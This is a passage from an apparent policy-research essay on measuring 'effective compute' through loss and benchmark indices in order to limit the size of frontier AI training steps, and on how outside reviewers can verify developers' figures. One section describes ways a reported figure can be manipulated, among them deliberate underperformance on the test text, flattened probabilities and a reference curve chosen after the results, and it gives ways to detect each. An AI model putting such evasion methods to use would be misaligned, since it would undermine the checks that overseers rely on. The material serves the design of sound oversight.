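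Both models in an increment should be measured against the same reference. After the reference changes, it also makes sense to keep publishing results against the old one for as long as its curve can be read, so that others can see whether the two series diverge. A good time to replace the reference is before a frontier model's loss comes close to the old curve's floor, since an overlap measurement there would be useless.

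Publishing the whole function gives the most information, and it takes only two numbers, K and r, if the floors are shared and the power laws hold. Anyone can then calculate the multiplier at any scale and see how much of a step came from compute and how much from the difference in slope. To estimate r, the evaluator needs the losses of several models of different sizes trained with the developer's recipe. Companies that test changes on a series of small models, as Microsoft AI does, already have such runs.

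The function can't replace a single reference in a rule, because somebody still has to decide which number the limit applies to. An r estimated from small runs also may not hold at the frontier. If the developer's last few large models all used the same recipe, the evaluator can check this directly by fitting r to them and comparing the result with the estimate from the small runs.

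## How far equal loss means equal capability

Two models have the same effective compute if they predict the held-out text equally well. Base models trained on the same text and with equal loss also get roughly equal scores on many tests, though less reliably in mathematical reasoning. After post-training, models with equal loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

Equal loss may not mean equal capability, because loss is an average over all tokens, while an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one in a thousand tokens in the test text answers a reasoning problem, and a new model assigns the right answers a probability of 54% instead of 20%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 1, but its average loss falls by only 0.001. At a loss of 1.95 on Hoffmann and colleagues' original curve, that raises effective compute by about 2.5%. Loss can track abilities only if the model improves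 on rare, difficult tokens and ordinary ones together.

### Evidence from base models

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that loss and capability improve together. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against training loss. For each task, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. Points from 28 smaller models, each trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on these curves too. At equal loss, a small model trained for a long time therefore scored about the same as a larger one trained briefly.

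The curves were not straight lines. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Equal loss could still mean equal ability, but equal steps in effective compute can bring very unequal gains. A 4x step that brings the loss down to about 2.2 may leave the MMLU score unchanged, and the next 4x step may raise it a lot.

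Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokenizer and architecture the same, but probably only the training text has to match. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the training text largely determines how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also used loss on correct answers for hard tests such as GSM8K, because its models were too small to get many answers right. This loss is weaker evidence than a test score, because a model can improve on it and still give a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

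In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Sudden jumps make scores hard to forecast, but they are not a problem for matching models by loss, because two models may well jump at the same loss. Noisy and missing trends are more worrying, because on those tasks loss gives little information about ability.

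Their comparison of models trained on different texts matters more for effective compute. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve faster when it was measured on computer code. Equal loss is therefore a poor guide to capability when the training texts differ, as they usually do between a frontier model and the reference.

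In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that equal loss means equal capability as long as the training data stays fixed. They studied where in each layer a Transformer should normalize its activations, the numbers that pass through the network, and concluded from losses that normalizing before each block works better as models grow. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives a reason for caution. At one learning rate, a model that normalized before each block had a slightly lower training loss than a newer design called Keel, but Keel did better on the tests.

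### Equal loss, different abilities

In principle, two models can have the same loss but not be equally useful as starting points for further training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified text from artificial grammars and from another language model so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They tested what each model had learned by training a simple classifier on its internal representations. Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text.

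They also trained a model to do badly on the tests while keeping its loss low. Its loss was 3.206, compared with 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size, but its accuracy was 83.1% instead of 89.9% on one task and 42.3% instead of 49.2% on another. Their explanation is that ordinary training tends towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and that these solutions adapt better to new tasks. Larger models have flatter solutions available.

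This result shows that the problem can occur, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem is. Liu and colleagues worked close to the lowest possible loss, where all models make nearly the same predictions and would write much the same text. They saw differences only when they trained a classifier on top of the models. Models of real text are much further from the lowest possible loss.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect with real text. They trained one-billion-parameter models that differed only in weight decay, using 140 tokens per parameter. The loss was 2.609 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0. But after further training on step-by-step reasoning tasks, both of the models with higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest. On the original curve of Hoffmann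 and colleagues, which is only a rough guide for other text, the model with a weight decay of 0.1 has about 1.9 times the effective compute of the model with 1.0. Ranking these two models by effective compute would therefore give the wrong order for their performance after the further training. Han and colleagues caution that in very large or heavily overtrained models, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh this effect.

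Sparse models may be the most important exception, because so many frontier models are sparse. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of sparse models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts, 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Adding experts always lowered the loss on general text. It also improved scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. But adding experts beyond a certain number made the models worse on GSM8K, a mathematics test. At equal loss, models that used more compute per token were better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the difference.

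If this carries over to dense models, measuring sparse models against a dense reference overstates their reasoning ability. The matching dense model would have the same loss but use more compute per token, so it would probably reason better. But part of the effect may come from a shortage of training text. The sparsest models had few training tokens per parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters.

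### Small models trained on a lot of text

Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model costs less to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compiled the number of training tokens per parameter for 257 base models. The median was 210 for dense models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 6,800 for smaller ones. The usual compute-optimal ratio is about 20. An overtrained model has a higher loss than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute.

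Effective compute can be assigned to an overtrained model in two ways. One is to multiply the model's actual compute by its recipe's multiplier, as measured on compute-optimal runs. The other is to estimate how much compute a compute-optimal reference model would need to perform equally well. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it wrote that the model improved on the larger Claude 3 Opus but did not trigger the 4x threshold. Sonnet was much cheaper to use than Opus, so it was probably more overtrained. Anthropic could have used either method, and commentators disagreed about what the comparison meant.

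Three invented models show how much the two readings can differ. All use the reference recipe, except that Model B is overtrained. Since the recipe's multiplier is 1, the first reading equals each model's actual training compute. The losses and the last column come from the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Effective compute from loss (FLOP) |
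|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.131 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| B | 3.3 billion | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 × 10²² | 2.121 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| C | 30 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.029 | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The steps from A to B and from B to C are both 3x increases in actual compute, but measured by loss they are 1.2x and 7.5x. If a 4x limit applied to actual compute, a developer could get around it by releasing an overtrained model in between. Matching losses would show that the second step exceeds the limit.

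Loss matching also fits the definition, because C_eff depends only on a model's loss and the reference curve. However, the multiplier then no longer describes the recipe alone. Model B's multiplier is 0.4, although its recipe differs from the reference only in how it splits compute. An evaluator should use compute-optimal runs to measure how good a developer's recipe is. Actual compute times the recipe multiplier from those runs is also worth reporting next to the loss-based figure, since it indicates how strong a model the developer could have trained with the same resources.

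For real models, the gap can be larger than in the example. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. On the refitted curve, a model with the same number of parameters and training tokens, trained with the reference recipe, has an effective compute of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much. This figure is rough because it comes from applying the law at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

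In base models, Du and colleagues found little sign that overtraining changes the relation between loss and ability. After post-training, however, the extra training text may add less ability than the lower loss suggests. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, roughly the level of a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

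Springer and colleagues traced this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their parameters as they train. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, those trained longer lost more of their ability to predict text. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter version trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may occur only at extreme ratios of text to parameters. *EvoLM* (2025), which trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, found that the benefit of more text had mostly run out by 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, both before and after post-training.

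Overtrained models take less compute to run, an advantage that loss doesn't measure. A user can sample many answers with the compute a larger model would use for one, and keep the best. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining is a better use of compute when a developer budgets for training and repeated sampling together. If two models have equal loss and are given equal compute to run, the smaller one may therefore solve more problems, provided there is a way to recognize a correct answer.

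### What post-training does to loss

Post-training turns a base model into a product, but both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. On a web page, the text after a question may be another question or an advertisement, but an instruction-tuned model gives a high probability to an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Training this way on mathematics may concentrate probability on a few of the many styles of solution that human authors use.

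Springer and colleagues further trained models with 30 million parameters on mathematics, code and question answering, and their loss on C4 web text rose. The increase was larger with higher learning rates and longer original training. Suppose post-training raises a frontier model's loss from 1.95 to 2.00. Its effective compute falls by a factor of 3.1 on the original curve of Hoffmann and colleagues, even if the model has become much more capable.

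Larsen objected that longer reasoning leaves loss unchanged. The same is true of tools, because neither alters the model's parameters. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticized rules based on raw training compute for missing capability gains from such methods. Using loss to correct raw compute doesn't help, because these gains don't show up in loss either.

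A base model's loss doesn't reflect gains from later training, which can be large. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems step by step, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a developer doubled the effective compute of its base model and added reasoning training for the first time, the combined step would be about 20x, but a measurement of the base model would show only 2x. When that model was compared with its successor, both would have reasoning training, so the measured step would leave out only the improvements in that training.

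The gain from reasoning training surely varies with the task and the base model, so multiplying every reasoning model's effective compute by ten would give wrong estimates for some. Forethought points out that nobody has published a function that gives the multiplier at each level of compute. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward, and small models seem to level off far below large ones. Evaluators therefore can't measure the gain on small models and extrapolate, as they can with the reference curve. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10x a year for all software improvements, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. It adds that developers have published too little about their post-training compute to work out a separate trend.

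Some researchers still apply effective compute to reasoning models, in a looser sense. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. On programming and mathematics contests, each was about one standard deviation of human performance better than the one before. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, so Redwood Research estimates, with large error bars, that a tenfold increase improves performance by about one standard deviation. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a similar figure.

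Despite the agreement, the two tenfold increases may not measure the same kind of compute. GPT-4's came mostly from pretraining, while o3's seems to have come from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had been 1% of o1's total training compute, multiplying it by ten would have raised the total by only 9%.

### When a model learns from another model

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student seems to need little compute because much of what it learned came from an earlier training run, by the same developer or another. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Its multiplier relative to its teacher's recipe is therefore about 30. Developers now also train on large amounts of AI-written text, which can have the same effect without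 formal distillation.

Suppose a teacher model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student comes close to its abilities with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Loss matching works fairly well for the student, because C_eff doesn't depend on how the student reached its loss. The student's actual compute is misleading because it leaves out the teacher's training. Including that would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer can use one teacher for dozens of students, and there is no obvious way to divide the teacher's compute among them.

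The multiplier a developer gets from distillation also won't apply when it trains a frontier model stronger than any existing teacher. If a distilled model had a multiplier of 30x, multiplying the frontier model's planned compute by 30 would greatly overestimate its effective compute. And if the developer keeps the teacher for internal use, a rule that measures only released models misses the largest gain in capability.

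Even loss matching can fail if the student learns from the teacher's answers instead of general text. A few hundred thousand worked solutions from a strong reasoning model may greatly improve a student's mathematics but hardly change its loss on held-out prose. Loss matching then misses most of the improvement, as it does with any other post-training.

### Limiting post-training separately

The simplest fix is to use effective compute only for base models and cover post-training with another rule, such as the six-month interval in Anthropic's earlier policy. This uses loss where it works best, and elapsed time is hard to dispute.

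A fixed interval of six months doesn't show how much a model has improved. At the 3x a year that Anthropic estimated for post-training, six months would bring a gain of 1.7x. If a developer introduced reasoning training worth 10x within that period, the interval would stay the same. That may be acceptable for scheduling tests, because the tests would reveal the gain. To apply a limit on the size of steps, however, a developer needs to know how large the gain is.

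A regulator could limit the compute spent on post-training instead. It would then need to convert post-training compute into equivalent pretraining compute, and nobody has measured the conversion rate. Developers could also move instruction data and worked solutions into the last stage of pretraining, where they would count as part of the base model and their effect would mostly not show up in the measured loss. The definition should therefore also limit the kinds of text used to train the base model.

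### Matching benchmark scores

Evaluators can also measure effective compute with test scores instead of loss, by estimating how much compute a reference family of models would need to reach the same score. Davidson and colleagues compared improvements made after training this way. The method counts gains from post-training, tools and longer reasoning, and it works for models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

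Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out a version that needs no new training runs. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A single weighted average of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and within each family that average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To predict results on a particular task, they combined a few such averages into one score P. For a reference family with P = w · log C + b, the compute needed to match model M is then

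log C_eff = (P_M − b) / w

The reference family was Meta's Llama 2. Ten times the compute raised the main average by 0.52 for Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. By that average alone, a tenfold increase in OPT's compute is equivalent to only a 1.8-fold increase in Llama 2's. Benchmark curves can be even less parallel than loss curves.

The line for Llama 2 is also fitted to three models, all trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The smallest had about 290 tokens per parameter and the largest about 29, so the larger models were closer to compute-optimal, which probably makes the line too steep. An evaluator could avoid this by testing a series of compute-optimal reference models. But models trained with little compute can't score above chance on hard tests, so the curve would have to be fitted to a few models trained with much more.

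Benchmarks saturate at the top of their range. Suppose the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with each tenfold increase in compute. Raising accuracy from 50% to 51% then takes 1.1 times the compute, from 95% to 96% takes 1.7 times, and from 98% to 99% takes 5 times. A few errors in the answer key could therefore determine whether a developer had complied with a 4x limit.

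The other danger is training to the test. As with loss, a developer can choose training text that resembles the test. It can also reward a model for solving thousands of similar questions, which may raise the score much more than the general ability behind it. Epoch AI expects this to exaggerate measured progress only slightly, because models generalize to some extent from what they practice. That guess applies to developers competing for good scores. Under a limit on steps, a developer would instead have an incentive to make the model score badly or to leave out training that the benchmark would pick up.

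### A combined index

Combining many benchmarks reduces the dependence on any one of them. Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

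Here C_m is the model's capability (not compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model and benchmark on one scale, including models that never took the same test. When a benchmark saturates, harder ones can replace it. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

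Epoch's index agrees fairly well with independent evidence. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using separate results from tests of AI agents, and the rank correlation with the index was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings still disagree on the order of about one pair of models in six. An index of this quality can distinguish generations of models but may not reliably separate a 3x step from a 5x one.

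A single number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A large step in one dangerous skill could therefore barely move the index. Scores are least certain at the frontier, where a rule would apply, because hardly any model does well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. New data can also change the scores of old models, so a regulator would have to freeze the benchmarks and the fit before measuring a step.

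Hooker recommends replacing compute as the sole criterion with an index of several measures. For a limit on the size of steps, it would be better to keep loss as one of those measures, because loss shows improvements in a base model before anyone has worked out how to bring them out in post-training. An index shows what post-training, tools and longer reasoning add. The evaluator could measure the step in both loss and the index, and apply the limit to whichever is larger.

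To compare the two steps, the evaluator has to convert the index into compute, for example by using the average pace of progress. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and Anthropic estimated that effective compute, including post-training, grew 35x a year. Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. The difference of 0.14 is about three months of progress, or roughly a 2.5x step in effective compute, which agrees with Anthropic's statement that Sonnet did not trigger the 4x threshold. But a difference of 0.21 would have been a 4x step, so an error of 0.07 in either score could have reversed the conclusion.

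## Checking the figure a developer reports

Suppose a developer tells an outside reviewer that its new model has 3x the effective compute of its predecessor. With the two losses and the reference curve, the reviewer can redo the calculation in minutes. It takes longer to confirm that the losses come from the right models and that the developer didn't choose the curve or the text used to measure loss after seeing the results.

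Companies have begun to propose limits that would need such checks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the held-out losses of the company's base models and proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Developers normally want their losses to look low, but a developer under such a limit would want its newest model's loss to look high.

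### What the reviewer needs

| Item | What the reviewer does with it | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model checkpoints of both models, or a service that scores text with them | Measures both losses | Nearly everything from the weights, very little from a total loss |
| Reference models and their losses | Scores them on the test text and refits the curve | Nothing, if the recipe is public |
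| Fitting code | Repeats the fit and tries other constants | Nothing |
| Test text, or access to a trusted holder of it | Scores every model on the same documents | Nothing about the developer, but a leak would spoil the text |
| Training compute, parameters and tokens of both models | Checks whether the increment is plausible | The developer's spending and how efficient its recipe is |
| Log of loss and learning rate during training | Checks where in the run each checkpoint comes from | Parts of the recipe |

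A scoring service lets the developer keep its weights, but the reviewer has to know which model the service runs. On the day training ends, the developer can file a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. A reviewer who controls the computer that does the scoring can later confirm that the scored file has the same hash. The reviewer should also request the full list of token probabilities at a few random positions and check that each list adds up to one.

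The service has to report bytes as well as tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This gives Anthropic's models lower losses per token, so a naive comparison would place them closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, which is true if both companies disclose the token counts.

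Without a reference curve, a reviewer can't convert losses into effective compute, but can still judge whether its growth sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes OpenAI's reported losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Any reference curve of the usual shape gets flatter as loss falls, so if the measurements are sound, the growth rate of effective compute rose more than sevenfold.

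Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out set is small and that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and longer tokens, which raise the loss per token. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the acceleration, but it can't explain a break in 2026. Text from a company's codebase also favors models trained on more code of that kind. A reviewer with access to the 13 models could settle most of this by scoring them on other text, in bits per byte.

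### How the figure can go wrong

A developer that wants to report a small increase in effective compute can make the new model look worse or the old one look better. The same errors also happen by accident.

The easiest mistake is to score the wrong checkpoint. If the developer scores the new model before the learning rate has come down, its loss is too high. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original curve, a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.95 makes a 3x increase in effective compute look like 1.9x. A reviewer can spot this mistake in the training log, where the learning rate is still high at that checkpoint and the loss keeps falling after it. Another sign is that post-training started from a later checkpoint than the one the developer declared. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers with many post-trained variants of one model report only the best of them in each six-month period. A similar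 rule would work here, with the reviewer scoring several late checkpoints of each model and using the lowest loss.

A developer could also pick the reference after seeing the losses, and so choose which figure to report. The two published fits of the Chinchilla law, for example, give 3.1x and 6.0x for the same pair of losses. The clearest sign of a late choice is that the developer registered the recipe, the fitting method and the rule for excluding bad runs only after the new model's loss was known. In that case, the reviewer should treat the increment as one of several possible answers. The reviewer can rerun the fitting code with all the reference runs included and recalculate the developer's earlier increments on the new curve. If those shrink too, the change of reference explains part of why the latest increment is small.

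The reported step may be too small because the new model happens to be weak on the chosen text. In the invented example, the step was 2x on prose and 8x on code, so a developer who reported only the prose figure would have been accurate but misleading. Warning signs include steps that differ widely between domains and a step that jumps when the reviewer adds text the developer has never seen. Contamination of the predecessor's training data also makes the step look smaller, because it makes the old model look better than it was.

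A developer could also manipulate the figure deliberately. Larsen warns that a developer could make a model perform poorly on the relevant benchmark and then claim that effective compute had not risen, even if the model was clearly more capable. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection to loss, which he thinks a developer could easily raise with very little harm to useful abilities. Davidmanheim replies that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other metrics, but concedes that sabotaging it on a given dataset would be fairly easy.

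If the developer knows the test text, it can make the model's effective compute look lower by training the model to predict that text badly. The reviewer can detect this with fresh text from the same source. The reference models and the predecessor should have nearly the same loss on the old and fresh documents, so a new model that does much worse on the old ones stands out. A cruder trick, which works on any text, is to flatten all of the model's probabilities. This raises the loss without changing which words the model ranks as most likely. To test for flattening, the reviewer sharpens every prediction by the same amount and finds the amount that gives the lowest loss. An ordinary base model should need almost no correction, because training has already penalized underconfident and overconfident predictions.

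The most serious problem can arise without manipulation, when a developer moves its effort from pretraining to post-training. Mowshowitz observes that in OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning models. A reviewer who saw only the losses would have reported a small improvement. Signs of this shift are post-training compute that grows much faster than pretraining compute, and a jump in the finished model's benchmark scores that is far larger than the improvement in loss.

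### Training compute as a cross-check

Reviewers can check for manipulation by comparing the reported figure with the increase in training compute. If a developer trained its new model with 5x the compute and a recipe no worse than before, effective compute should have risen by at least about 5x. A reported increase of 3x would mean that the new recipe was 40% less efficient than the old one. Developers rarely adopt a worse recipe for their largest run, so the reviewer should ask why the figure is so low.

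One innocent explanation would be that the new model is overtrained, like the one in the previous section whose 3x increase in compute was worth only 1.2x. The reviewer therefore needs each model's parameter and token counts as well as its total compute. Putting these counts into the fitted law for both models shows what increase in effective compute an unchanged recipe would have produced.

The check catches only reports that are too low for the compute used. If the recipe doubled in efficiency and the developer hid exactly that gain, the reported increase in effective compute would equal the increase in actual compute and look normal. Distillation weakens the check further, because the record omits the teacher's compute. The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to leave out discarded branches of a training run. This is sensible for counting compute, but it means the record doesn't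 show how much research went into a better recipe.

Current laws with raw-compute thresholds rely mainly on the developer's own count. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and its 2025 guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and relies on penalties and whistleblowers instead of routine audits. An auditor can check such counts against hardware records. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a first estimate that multiplies the chip-days used by the chip's peak speed. This estimate is an upper bound because chips run below their peak speed. If they ran at 40% of peak, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be estimated at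 1.25 × 10²⁶. An auditor can calculate this estimate from invoices and logs, whereas measuring effective compute requires scoring the model on an agreed text.

### What a developer needs to keep secret

If the reference recipe is public, the reviewer doesn't need the developer's most valuable secrets, which are its training recipe, corpus and own scaling curves. The main exception is searching the corpus for leaked test text, which the developer can do while the reviewer watches.

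Losses are sensitive too, though less so. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but judges shared safety measures to be more urgent. Competitors can tell from a loss how good a model is, but not how to build it. If they also know the training compute, they can work out the multiplier and so learn how much room there is to improve their own recipes. A reviewer can see both figures and publish only the increment, with a statement that it is consistent with the compute record.

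The closest precedent for such a review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and conducting some fifteen interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR's staff saw records and benchmark scores of unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. They could therefore check what the records implied but not whether a given model would produce the recorded scores, which would be a significant gap in a review of an effective compute claim.

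METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not on loss. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR may also have used loss privately, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic offered, which includes "a variety of metrics on pretraining". Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the later post, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's losses, but says he has no private information.

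An estimate of the pace of progress is also too coarse to check a single step. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace was worth 10x in effective compute. A year at 1.9 times that pace would be worth 79x, and METR's interval would run from 32x to 630x. METR had itself defined faster progress in terms of effective compute a year earlier. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), it asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, but some of them seem to have understood the terms differently.

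Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see where the gaps were, but they still had to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence. The number of redactions alone is a poor measure of openness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, lists no specific redactions for comment but notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

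Access to the private version still provided more detail than the public statement. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Readers need the estimate and its range when a figure is near a threshold, because "below two" could mean 1.2 or 1.97.

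An agreement to review effective compute should specify in advance what the developer can't redact. That should include at least the increment, its range, the result of each check and the reviewer's reasons for any doubt. None of these would reveal the training recipe. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after METR's assessment, so companies may be willing to disclose more than this.

### A specimen declaration

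The following declaration is for two invented models, Heron 1 and its successor Heron 2.

| Choice | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Recipe | Public dense Transformer with AdamW, 25 tokens per parameter, public corpus; frozen in January 2026, before Heron 2's training began |
| Reference runs | 90 runs from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP; readings allowed up to 10²⁷ |
| Curve for prose | L = 0.52 + 0.30 · (C/10²²)^(−0.15) |
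| Curve for code | L = 0.20 + 0.14 · (C/10²²)^(−0.15) |
| Other acceptable fits | Irreducible loss from 0.51 to 0.53 for prose and 0.195 to 0.205 for code, with the other constants refitted |
| Text | 20 megabytes of commissioned prose and 20 of unpublished code, in fixed proportions of five programming languages; a standards body holds both |
| Unit and scoring | Bits per byte of the original text; windows of 8,192 bytes, moved 512 bytes at a time; the reviewer ran both models |
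| Checkpoints | Base models at the end of pretraining; hashes filed on the day each run ended |
| Combination | Equal weights on the logarithms of effective compute |
| Training compute | Heron 1: 200 billion active parameters, 16.7 trillion tokens, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron 2: 320 billion, 26 trillion, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Post-training | Not in the increment. Its compute rose from 2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A frozen benchmark index puts the step between the finished models at 5x, with a range of 3x to 8x |
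| Revision | The standards body reviews the recipe every two years and measures the latest model under both the old and the new one |

The measurements gave these results:

| Text | Loss, Heron 1 | Loss, Heron 2 | C_eff, Heron 1 (FLOP) | C_eff, Heron 2 (FLOP) | Increment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.5979 | 0.5879 | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5x | 2.2x–2.9x |
| Code | 0.2371 | 0.2307 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5x | 3.0x–4.5x |
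| Combined | – | – | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.0x | 2.6x–3.5x |

Most of the range comes from uncertainty in the reference curves. Refitting them with the lowest and highest acceptable irreducible losses gives a combined increment of 2.7x to 3.4x, assuming that the curves for prose and code err in the same direction. The rest comes from error in measuring the difference between the two models' losses. This error is 0.0005 for prose and 0.0003 for code.

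The compute record is consistent with the result. Training compute rose 2.5x while the number of tokens per parameter stayed almost the same, so a better recipe would account for the remaining gain of about 1.2x.

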